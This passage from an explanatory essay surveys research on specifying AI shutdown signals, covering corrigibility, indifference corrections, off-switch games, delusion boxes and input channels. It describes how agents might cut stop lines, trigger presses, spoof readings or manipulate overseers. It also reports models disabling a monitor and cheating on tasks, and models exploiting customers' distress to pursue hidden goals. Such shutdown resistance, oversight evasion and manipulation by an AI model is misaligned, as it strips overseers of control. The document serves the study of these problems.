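# Defining AI shutdown by a physical signal or an authenticated channel instead of a human decision

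## What is a shutdown signal, and why define it without the person who sends it?

A shutdown signal is the event or message that should make an AI system stop. For most machines, nobody needs to define it, because pressing the red button opens a circuit and cuts power to the motor. But the designers of an agent, a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, have to state what counts as being told to stop. A capable agent may follow that statement literally in situations they didn't anticipate.

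Suppose an agent runs a factory. It schedules the furnaces, orders parts and drives the overhead cranes. A stop line, which is just a pair of wires, runs from a button in the control room to the agent's computer. The designers want the agent to stop when told, and they could write that down in several ways:

- Stop when the overseer wants the factory to stop. (The overseer is the person or group meant to decide when the system stops.)
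- Stop when the stop line carries 24 volts.
- Stop when a message arrives with a valid digital signature, which only someone holding a secret key can produce.

All of these usually give the same result. But if a forklift crushes the cable and the stop line touches a live wire, the line carries 24 volts even though nobody wants anything to stop. An agent that goes by the voltage halts, while an agent that goes by the overseer's wishes keeps working, provided it can tell what happened. If the overseer is instead fifty metres from the button and shouts into the agent's microphones for it to stop, the agent that goes by her wishes stops and the one that goes by the voltage keeps working. Requiring a signature prevents the accidental stop, since a short circuit can't produce one, but a thief who copies the key can stop the factory as easily as the overseer can.

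The voltage and the signature each identify an event without specifying who caused it. The press event is the exact condition that the specification counts as "the button has been pressed". A signal-based definition of shutdown mentions only the press event and leaves out the sender and the sender's wishes and reasons. It therefore omits what people care about, which is whether someone with good judgement wants the machine off. The argument for using it anyway is that defining shutdown by a human decision can go badly wrong.

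### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) notes that it is easy to program a simple system to halt when someone presses a button. Problems arise with agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents that have no button.

The standard model of such an agent gives it a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose the factory agent's utility is the number of parts it finishes, a shift yields 1,000 parts, and there is a 1% chance that someone will stop the factory before the shift begins. The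 button then reduces expected output by 10 parts, so the agent will cut the wire if the effort of doing so would reduce output by less than that. The agent doesn't need to fear death to do this, because cutting the wire, like oiling the conveyor, raises expected output.

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite incentives like this one. A corrigible agent tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes and builds new systems. The shutdown problem is a miniature of all this. It asks for a utility function, for an agent with a shutdown button, that meets five requirements:

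1. Once someone presses the button, the utility function favours shutting down.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It favours building new agents, successors included, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its normal goal, the one it has before any press.

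An agent might try to prevent a press of its shutdown button or try to cause one, and fixing either problem tends to create the other. After a press the agent switches to a shutdown goal, and the designers must decide how much utility that goal offers. If it offers too little, the agent has an incentive to prevent the press, and if it offers too much, the agent has an incentive to cause one. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might then do something harmful to frighten people into pressing it. One remedy is an indifference correction, a term added to the utility function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not the press occurs. Soares and colleagues showed that their version still left the agent unwilling to give up anything, however little, to keep new machinery responsive to the button, and they knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. *Corrigibility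 Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) has since presented a construction that works on nearly any goal and meets every requirement except the one about new agents, for which there is an extension.

### Signals and forced stops

Cutting the factory's mains supply also stops the agent, but this is a forced stop, which acts on the hardware and works whatever the agent's goal is. A shutdown signal as described by the five requirements works through the agent's goal. When the agent observes the press event, its utility function ranks stopping above every other action, so it stops.

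A forced stop needs no cooperation at the moment of use, which is a great advantage if the goal is faulty. Before that moment, though, it doesn't change the arithmetic about the 10 parts. An agent with reason to cut its stop line has the same reason to install a backup generator. A forced stop is also crude. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent halfway through constructing a building, and ask whether it should drop control of its heavy machinery as soon as the signal comes, perhaps endangering people nearby. A factory running cranes and furnaces constantly faces the same problem. An agent that stops through its goal can set its load down first, if the designers have described a safe shutdown correctly, which is itself hard.

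### The press as evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, presents a rival to signal-based definitions and supports it with a theorem. It models an agent that wants to maximise a person's utility but does not know exactly what that utility is. The agent is considering an action and has three options: act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either lets it proceed or presses the off switch. A rational person presses the switch exactly when the action would be bad for her, so a press gives the agent information about her utility. The theorem is that, if the person is rational, deferring is never worse than the best alternative, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action might turn out either good or bad.

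An example shows where the benefit comes from. The factory agent is considering a new furnace schedule. It believes the schedule is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| What the agent does | Average if the schedule is good (0.6) | Average if it is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
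| Defers to a well-informed overseer | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defers to a coin flip | +5 | −5 | 1 |

The well-informed overseer stops the action in the bad case and allows it in the good one, which is worth 4 more than acting at once. The coin flip stops the action half the time in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that if the press is a chance event unrelated to the action's value, which they compare to a lightning strike, deferring yields a mixture of what the agent would get by acting and by switching off. That mixture can never be worth more than the better of the two.

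To this agent, then, a bare voltage is lightning. If the designers specify the press event and tell the agent nothing about who causes it, they forfeit the reason for deferring that the theorem supplies, and something else has to make the agent comply. That could be a utility function that rewards stopping after a press event, or a fixed rule in the program. (An agent that knows a competent overseer sits by the button can of course read the voltage as evidence of what she wants. But then the agent's model of her is doing the work, and the definition has stopped being signal-based in anything but name.)

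The evidential view handles the crushed cable well. It also handles an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not offer its passenger an off switch. But the discretion that lets the car overrule a toddler also lets an agent overrule an overseer, and the more confident the agent is, the more readily it does so. In the furnace example, if the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the agent defers as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a more confident agent, a personal assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer the assistant receives is always correct.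 Because asking adds so little, the assistant books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%. The errors could come from an owner who misstates her preferences or from noise in the channel, the physical and digital path by which the signal arrives.

Missing information can weaken the result even when nobody makes a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a file-deletion task in which the person and the AI each know something the other does not. Always deferring to the person scores 1 on average, while the best policy, which sometimes acts without deferring, scores 1.75.

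Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends the evidential view where the stakes are highest. Thorstad replaces the button with a "shutdown request" and treats the request as credible evidence that continuing may end in catastrophe. An agent with even moderate concern for human preferences should then want to stop. Thorstad also drops the ban on the agent causing the button to be pressed, because an agent whose actions are leading to disaster may do well to encourage people to shut it down. This is a fair reply to the assumption that capable agents will resist shutdown by default. But it depends on the agent having roughly the right concern for people, and a shutdown button exists partly in case the agent lacks that concern.

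### Why leave the person out

That last worry is the main motive for signal-based definitions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines agents of the off-switch kind whose programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which an AI learns a person's goals by working with her.) In Carey's game, there is a 10% chance of a sign error in the agent's reward function, the built-in rule that translates a person's preferences into rewards. In half of those faulty cases, the agent pursues an outcome worth −50 to the person and ignores the instruction to shut down, because its faulty reward function rates the outcome highly. Its uncertainty about her preferences does not help, because the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain. The person loses on average, whatever strategy she adopts.

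Carey then hard-codes the agent to shut down on instruction, whatever it believes about the person giving the instruction. That person can now order the safe action, which gains her 1 if the agent is sound, and shut down a faulty agent, which gains her 0. Her average gain rises to 0.9. Carey calls this a "hard override", and its effect is close to that of a forced stop. However, the losses return if the agent can avoid the situations in which the instruction could reach it. The comparison still supports Carey's broader argument that shutdown should depend on something like "one small verified module" rather than on an entire model of human preferences being free of errors. Engineers can test whether a line carries 24 volts, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a program has understood what the overseer wants.

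The agent in Hudson's paper accepts changes that arrive through "designated channels". The mathematics represents only whether a signal came through one of these channels and does not model the sender. Hudson observes that the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem.

Another reason to leave the person out of the definition is the risk of manipulation. In a conversation published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), the researcher Scott Garrabrant argues that modelling people is dangerously close to manipulating them, in the sense that someone inspecting the system's internals would struggle to tell the two apart. Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, partly agrees but thinks that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task. Shah also worries that avoiding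 human models could mean limiting human oversight, since overseeing how a system reasons tends to teach it about humans.

Evidence from current systems gives Garrabrant's concern some support. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models a hidden goal on behalf of the business deploying them. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 of those used the customer's disclosed distress or money trouble to do it. One model had always recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher, but switched to the voucher once it had the hidden goal, citing the customer's tight finances. However, a model that knows little about people isn't necessarily safe. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, found that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did no better than chance at persuading a strictly rational bot when it had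 to discover for itself what the bot knew and valued. Yet o3 was better than humans at persuading human targets, most clearly when the experimenters showed it the targets' states of mind.

For shutdown, this makes the second motive weaker than the first. A signal-based definition removes the person from the agent's specification but not from its environment. A factory agent that bargains with suppliers will learn a lot about people, and it could use that knowledge to talk the overseer out of pressing the button, however the designers define a press.

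Designs that let people decide on shutdown work well only if those people can tell when the AI should stop and then act on it, as Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, and they may prefer to keep benefiting from the AI. Defining the signal as a button press, without specifying who presses it, at least allows a smoke detector or an automatic monitor to trigger it, though someone still has to choose the monitor and set its threshold.

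### Three tests for a signal-based definition

A designer who defines the shutdown signal without the person who sends it has to ask what the system will protect. The agent might maintain the wire but let the button rust, or maintain the button but lock people out of the control room.

The designer also has to ask whom the system will obey. The key-holder is whoever can produce a valid signal, and neither a voltage nor a signature guarantees that the key-holder is the overseer.

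The system must also deal with bad signals. Some are sent by accident, through a fault or a slip. Others are forged by someone without authority or obtained by threatening an authorised person. An agent that obeys every signal will make false stops, halting when no authorised person wanted it to. But if the agent is allowed to doubt signals, it will eventually doubt a genuine one and keep the cranes moving after the overseer has pressed the button, which is a missed stop.

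## Can a goal refer to a button press without referring to a person?

The standard formal model of the shutdown problem already contains a goal that refers to a button press without referring to a person. Soares and colleagues divide the agent's life into three steps: an action a1, an observation o from a finite set, and a second action a2. The button counts as pressed if o belongs to a subset of the possible observations called Press.

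In the model's story, programmers decide whether to press the button after the agent's first action and before its second. The formulas leave out the programmers and give the agent only a probability for each observation given its first action, written p(o; a1). An action that makes the programmers more likely to press the button therefore raises the probability of Press in the same way as an action that makes a short circuit more likely. For the factory agent, Press could contain every observation in which the stop line reads 24 volts, or every observation in which a message passes the signature check.

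So designers can write the goal down, at least in a model where they are given the set Press. They must then worry about how the agent behaves before a press, while it can still affect whether one happens.

### A fixed reward for stopping

The designers start with two utility functions, U_N for the normal goal and U_S for the shutdown goal. The obvious way to combine them is to set the agent's utility to U_N if the button is not pressed and to U_S if it is. In the simplest version, U_S gives a fixed reward *c* for shutting down and less for anything else.

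Taken alone, U_S would produce the same behaviour whatever the size of *c*, because adding a constant to a utility function never changes which action ranks highest. Once the designers join it to U_N, the size matters, because the agent can compare *c* with what it would get by carrying on. Suppose the factory agent expects to finish 1,000 parts in a shift and thinks there is a 10% chance of a press. It could spend time cutting the stop line and lose 5 parts, or set off a false alarm, which also loses 5 parts and raises the chance of a press to 60%.

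| First action | Parts if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1,000 | 10% | 900 + 0.1*c* |
| Cut the stop line | 995 | 0% | 995 |
| Set off a false alarm | 995 | 60% | 398 + 0.6*c* |

The agent prefers cutting the line to leaving it alone if *c* is below 950, and it prefers the false alarm if *c* is above 1,004. Soares and colleagues prove the general versions. Their Theorem 1 shows that if an action is worse by the standard of the agent's normal goal but makes a press less likely, there is always some level of *c* below which the agent prefers that action. Theorem 2 shows that if such an action instead makes a press more likely, there is always some level of *c* above which the agent prefers it.

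The factory agent leaves the button alone when *c* is between 950 and 1,004. This range exists only because the agent loses 5 parts by tampering. If it lost 1 part, the safe range would run from 990 to 1,000.8. The smaller the loss, the closer the designers have to set *c* to the 1,000 that the agent expects without a press. They also have to keep it close as that expectation changes. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery, which gives it a new reason to prevent its shutdown. In the factory, a customer who doubles the order would have the same effect, and a cracked furnace would make the agent want the button pressed.

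### The indifference correction

The remedy is to let the reward for stopping move with the agent's expectations. Soares and colleagues adapt a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, one of the paper's four authors. They leave the utility at U_N when there is no press, and when there is one they set it to U_S plus a correction, f(a1), which depends on the agent's first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

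Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the average of U_N over the cases without a press, given that the agent has done a1, and the other term is the average of U_S over the cases with a press. The first term is a bonus that makes up for everything the agent loses by stopping, and the second is a penalty that removes whatever it would have gained from the shutdown goal.

After a press, the agent obeys by choosing the second action with the highest U_S (Theorem 3). By then a1 is in the past, so f(a1) is fixed and adds the same amount to every possible second action. Although f depends on how the agent will behave after a press, that behaviour does not depend on f, so the definition is not circular.

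Before a press, the agent has no reason to tamper with the button. Write *x* for E[U_N | no press; a1]. If no press comes, the agent's expected utility is *x*. If one comes, it is E[U_S | press; a1] plus the correction, which also equals *x*. If a press has probability *q*, the total is *qx* + (1 − *q*)*x* = *x*, which doesn't depend on *q*. The factory agent now values leaving the button alone at 1,000 and both kinds of tampering at 995, so it leaves the button alone. It would do the same even if tampering lost it only a thousandth of a part. Theorem 4 generalizes this by showing that the agent takes whichever of two first actions has the higher *x*. For the same reason, the agent will give up nothing to keep the button working.

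According to Theorem 5, until the agent observes a press, it acts exactly like an agent with the plain goal U_N that believes no press will come. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, objects that agents of Armstrong's type will make long-term investments even if they are almost sure to stop before the investments pay off. For example, a factory agent with a 90% chance of being shut down by midnight would still order steel for the spring.

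### The coin and the arm

The more serious problem comes from the words "no press" in the formula for *x*. The agent maximises an average over the cases without a press, so it can raise that average either by doing its job better or by changing which cases have no press.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss. The agent observes both the coin and the button but cannot affect the coin. Under its normal goal, it scores 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. For its first action, it can either watch or build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

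If the agent watches, the button's state doesn't depend on the coin. Half of the cases with no press are heads and half are tails, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Every case with no press is then heads, so the average is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. Because this average is higher, the agent builds the arm.

The coin still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction gives the agent the value it would have expected had there been no press. With the arm in place, that value is 10, the full value of heads. The agent therefore receives 10 on every toss, which is 5 more than it would expect without the arm, so it would give up any amount less than 5 to have the arm in place.

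A coin and a toy arm do no harm, but the agent could use the same method with any gamble. It could risk the factory on a furnace schedule that nearly always fails, if it first made sure that failure would trigger a press. The agent also has an incentive to prevent presses. If an arm were already set up to press the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it. And if the overseers tend to shut the agent down when it gains something very valuable, it has a reason to change the overseers. Soares and colleagues call this behavior managing the news. It violates the requirements that the agent neither cause nor prevent a press.

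The definition doesn't exclude the arm. Press is a set of observations that includes "button down, coin tails", whether the overseer's finger or the agent's own machine pushed the button. Counting only presses by the overseer is the natural repair, but it would stop the arm without removing the agent's incentive to get the button pressed. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent with no access to its button can commit in advance to doing something destructive whenever the news is bad. The overseer then presses the button herself, freely and for an excellent reason, and the agent gets its 10. This would also satisfy a definition that required her to want the shutdown.

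The problem therefore comes from averaging over the cases with no press, and a definition that names the sender has the same problem. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix it, but they did not develop the idea. The agent would estimate what would happen if there were no press, rather than what is probably true given that there was none. Later proposals remove the incentive in several ways, and they also define the event without referring to a person.

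### Keeping the press out of what the agent learns

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, leave the button press out of the agent's goal. Their agents learn by reinforcement, trying actions and keeping running estimates of the reward that follows. In one example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the average reward for a trip outside is only 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

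Orseau and Armstrong make interruption part of the agent's program. A function, I, takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns a probability of interruption. It can respond to a remote control, a digitally signed message, or a camera image of the edge of a cliff. Its definition doesn't mention a person. The designers choose what it responds to, so that people can interrupt the agent only in the ways the designers specify. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate policy, such as standing still, and the learning algorithm treats this as if the agent had chosen it.

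The override must also not affect the agent's value estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already meets this requirement because it estimates the value of each action by assuming that the best available action comes next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that actually came next, including forced ones, so it learns to avoid places where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead.

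The proofs require the agent to try every action in every situation infinitely often. Constant interruption would prevent that, so the program caps the probability of interruption below 1 and raises the cap towards 1 over time. As a result, the agent sometimes ignores the button early on. The designers must also have specified the reward function correctly. In theory, the results extend to an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. But Hudson points out that the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. A factory agent that knows about its own stop line doesn't meet this requirement.

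### Two subagents with opposite beliefs

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell split the agent into two subagents, each with a veto over what the whole agent does. If either uses its veto, the agent takes some default action. One subagent pursues the normal goal on the counterfactual assumption do(button = unpressed), and the other pursues the shutdown goal on the counterfactual assumption do(button = pressed). The do() notation, which comes from the study of causation, means setting a variable directly and cutting its links to whatever normally causes it.

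This solves the problem of the coin and the arm. Once the arm exists, an agent that learns the button is up can infer that the coin landed heads. Setting the button to "up" by fiat gives the agent no information about the coin, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, minus the utility lost in building it.

Each subagent acts as though it were certain about the button, so the two agree to bet control of the agent on the outcome. The normal subagent takes over if the button stays up, and the shutdown subagent takes over if it goes down. Neither acts as though it could influence the button, so neither should try to. The shutdown subagent would also veto a plan to build a helper that ignores the button, as long as that plan is worse for shutdown than the default action. Wentworth and Lorell are least sure that the agent won't manipulate the button, because bets with outside parties who hold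 ordinary beliefs might restore the incentive to do so. For a button that could go down at any time, they propose one subagent for each possible time of the first press.

The mathematics leaves the person unmentioned and also, through the do() operation, cuts the button off from all its causes, including the overseer's finger. A commenter on the proposal pointed out that the agent would therefore bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. Another commenter worried that a subagent certain that the agent is about to stop might veto investments, such as a plan that loses 1 now and returns 10 at every later step. The reply was that this depends on how the shutdown utility function scores the plan, which is true, but it means the designers have to get that function right as well. They also have to choose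 the default action. If they choose "do nothing", which seems safe, and the shutdown subagent can't do better than that, it will veto everything and the factory will never make a part.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley starts from a theorem that he proved in 2024 and that Thorstad restates. In the theorem's setup, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and these actions change only the probability of a press. Most of the six assumptions are ordinary consistency conditions, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it prefers a higher chance of what it prefers. The sixth is that the agent doesn't mind tampering as such. Under these assumptions, an agent with any preference for what happens if the button stays up will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try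 to cause one.

Thorstad objects that the theorem includes a button and some probabilities but no person. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when told to. The theorem covers what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, and a request may change those preferences if the agent cares what people want.

To escape the theorem, the agent must have no preference between stopping and continuing. Exact indifference is too fragile, because an agent indifferent between stopping now and finishing 1,000 parts will prefer finishing 1,001 parts to stopping now. Thornley proposes a lack of preference that remains when one option improves. A trajectory is a complete course of events for the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different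 lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley's method for training agents to have these preferences has worked in simple settings.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random. On this account, a competent agent never treats any length as impossible, so resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every length and differ only in the odds. Under a further principle, which Thornley calls neutrality, an agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Similarly, if an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

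His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip and makes a later shutdown much likelier.

| | Total if it stops early | Total if it stops late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists. A neutral agent compares only options of the same length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at each length, and allows it. The argument assumes that resisting uses resources the agent could have used for its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power.

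Thornley notes that designers can define "shutdown" here as the receipt of a specific signal. In this proposal, that definition gives a robot a reason to avoid damage. Suppose a litter-collecting robot at a busy road is certain that the signal will come at the fifth step. If it crosses at once, it has an even chance of surviving and earning 1 at each of four steps, and an even chance of being wrecked by a car and earning nothing, so it earns 2 on average. If it waits for a gap, it earns 3. If any loss of function counted as shutdown, the robot would have no preference between a long working life and one cut short by a car. Because only the signal counts, the trajectories have the same length, and the robot waits.

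Neutral agents can be reckless about the signal itself. Thornley imagines one that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, where stealing makes it 99% likely to stop before it earns another $100. Stealing brings in $1 more whether the agent stops early or late, so it steals. Thorstad compares this with the bad argument that you should evade taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be richer for not having paid. In a similar case that Thornley borrows from earlier work in decision theory, a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10, and you reason that you would rather not have paid whether the windscreen ends up smashed or intact. This reasoning fails because you would gladly give $10 for an intact windscreen, and paying makes one more likely. A neutral agent has no such preference between stopping late and stopping early, so its choice is consistent, but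 the user still stands to lose the $100. Thornley's practical answer is that people can stop such an agent and retrain it to dislike theft.

A neutral agent can also manage the news, because it averages over the cases in which shutdown comes at the same time. In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss goes well. The agent builds the robot because this raises its expected earnings given a late shutdown from $2.50 to about $3.33, and leaves them at $2 given an early one. Thornley expects this to matter little, since it works only if the agent can bind itself before the toss. After the toss, a neutral agent would consider resistance a waste of resources, however the coin landed. But an agent that runs a factory may well be able to bind itself in this way, since building machines that act later is a normal part of its work.

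### Scoring each action as if the agent had refused

Hudson's construction leaves the sender out of the mathematics. It uses a function, τ, that equals 1 in states where a signal has just arrived through a designated channel and 0 in all others. The signal can carry any change of goal, including shutdown. The construction first lets the agent refuse these signals without penalty, so the agent has no reason to put effort into cutting wires or misleading people. It then changes the agent's rewards so that the agent doesn't refuse.

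Hudson illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid to a target. The agent must pass a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown signal, and a button off the direct path disables the tile. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 2, and the tile sends its signal half the time.

| Action | Worth under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse signals | 10 | 10 |
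| Go straight, accept signals | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Detour to the button, refuse signals | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accept signals | 8 | 8 + δ |

The new reward for an action is the value it would have had under the original goal if the agent refused all signals, plus a small bonus, δ, for accepting them. Going straight and accepting now has the highest reward. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and later rewards don't count, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal. It can still act with foresight, because the estimate of an action's value includes the action's later effects. The agent gains nothing from an arm that presses the button on tails, since it scores that option as though it would ignore the press.

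The agent's original goal must not include preserving that goal for its own sake. Performance is guaranteed not to suffer only if the environment responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. Tampering with the channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it has no reason to avoid tampering. The agent also needs good estimates of what would happen if it refused, which are hard to get if training has taught it always to accept. Hudson suggests making a choice to accept take effect only with some probability during training, and lowering that probability as training goes on.

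In one of Hudson's experiments, small simulated agents faced two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which belonged to a designated channel. The agents were meant to disable the undesignated tile and leave the other working. Those with the transformed goal did this at a high rate, while those with ordinary training almost never did, even with extra rewards for updates or a hard-coded rule to accept them. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. When the prompt instead described the transformed goal, they did so 1% of the time, though they still cheated in about nine cases out of ten. The language-model result shows that current models can follow such a goal when a prompt spells it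 out, which is easier than acquiring it through training.

Hudson treats τ as given, so designers who adopt the construction still have to decide which physical states it should mark with a 1.

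## Which physical event counts as the press?

Hudson's function τ and the set Press that Soares and colleagues use both leave the designers to choose which physical event counts as the press. In the factory, they could choose any of several events. When the overseer pushes the button, a metal contact closes behind it and puts 24 volts on the stop line. At the far end of the line, an input card measures the voltage and sends a data packet to the agent's computer, where a program writes a 1 into a memory cell that the agent reads. Normally this takes a few milliseconds, and it doesn't matter which event the specification names. But each event can happen without the one before it, or fail to happen when it should.

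| Event | How it could happen anyway | How it could fail to happen | A fault that an agent caring only about this event would ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button goes down | A spanner falls on it | A locked cover keeps the overseer's finger off it | The overseer is locked out of the control room |
| The contact closes | A metal shaving bridges the gap | Grime insulates the metal | The button is jammed in the up position |
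| The line carries 24 volts at the card | The cable touches a live wire | Someone cuts the cable | Someone has torn the button off the wall |
| The packet arrives | Another machine sends an identical packet | The card crashes | The stop line is cut |
| The memory cell holds a 1 | A software bug overwrites the cell | The program hangs before writing | The network cable is unplugged |

An agent that cares whether the button is down can still use events later in the chain as evidence. Suppose it monitors the button through both a camera and the stop line. If the camera shows the button going down while the line is dead, the agent stops. If the line carries 24 volts while the camera shows the button up, it may conclude that the cable is damaged and keep working. An agent that cares about the memory cell would keep working in the first case and stop in the second. It can be nearly certain whether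 its event has happened, but that event is the furthest from anything the overseer did.

A system can also satisfy a specification in a way that nobody thought to list. Soares and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, which used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. One of the designs used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and output the required signal by picking it up from nearby computers instead of generating it.

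### Observations and states of the world

Designers can define the press by what the agent observes or by the state of something outside it. Under an observation-based definition, a press occurs whenever the agent receives a certain input, such as a reading of 24 volts. Under a world-based definition, a press occurs whenever the button is down, regardless of the agent's inputs.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), showed how goals that depend on observations can go wrong. They put a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box applies a function *d* to each observation from the environment and passes the result to the agent. The agent chooses *d* as part of each action. At first *d* leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a function that outputs whatever the agent chooses.

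Suppose an agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent averages *r* per step without using the box and believes with probability *P* that the box exists. Setting the box to show a constant reward of 1 yields an expected reward of at least *P* per step. Leaving the box alone yields at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get the full reward whenever there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds, and exploring will raise *P* above it.

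Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined on its observations will also use the box. An agent that tries to predict its observations will too, because the box can supply a very predictable stream. Of the four kinds of agent they consider, only the one that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box all the time, because it can't learn much about the world from a program it wrote itself. They offer these as arguments, not full proofs.

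In the factory, a reprogrammable input card would serve as a delusion box. Suppose the press is defined as a reading of 24 volts. If the fixed reward for stopping is too low, the agent can set the card to report zero volts permanently. The overseer can then push the button without causing a press, because the press depends only on the reading. If the reward is too high, the agent can set the card to report 24 volts and collect it. An indifference correction removes both motives, but a card that fails without the agent's interference will still produce false readings, and this definition counts them as correct.

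In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed the alternative, in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. Hibbard illustrates this with an owner whose two dogs are out of sight. The owner believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares about their happiness, which a film of happy dogs would not improve.

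Hibbard gives an example in which the environment has three hidden variables, each true or false. The agent normally observes two of them and scores 1 whenever it correctly matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations with values of its own. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them takes the wrong value 1% of the time, and the agent has to keep observing to catch these exceptions. If it overwrites its observations, its guesses gradually get worse, and a guess no better than chance scores only 0.5 on average. Hibbard proves that this agent does not overwrite its observations. The result depends on the 1% of exceptions, because if the pattern always held, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe.

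Overseers are not perfectly predictable, so an agent that cares about the actual button has a continuing reason to track its state accurately. It gains nothing by faking the card's readings, because the button would still be down. But if the rewards for stopping and continuing are out of balance, it could gain by wedging the button so nobody can push it. A world-based definition therefore protects against false readings but still needs something like the indifference correction.

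The harder problem is that the agent's model must contain something that corresponds to the button. Designers can program a complete model for a game like chess, but an agent in the physical world has to learn most of its model after they have written its utility function. Hibbard proposes writing the utility function as a description, possibly with pictures, that the agent matches to something in its model after learning it. He assumes that algorithms for this matching exist and concedes that a description may match nothing, or several things. The match may also change as the agent learns more. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Similarly, a factory agent that mistook the lunch bell for the stop button would halt every day at noon and keep running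 when the overseer pressed the real button.

### Holtman's input terminal

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, places the press inside the computer. The agent has an input terminal, a dedicated device through which authorised people can upload a new goal, including the goal of shutting down. Holtman splits the state of the world into three parts, written (i, p, x):

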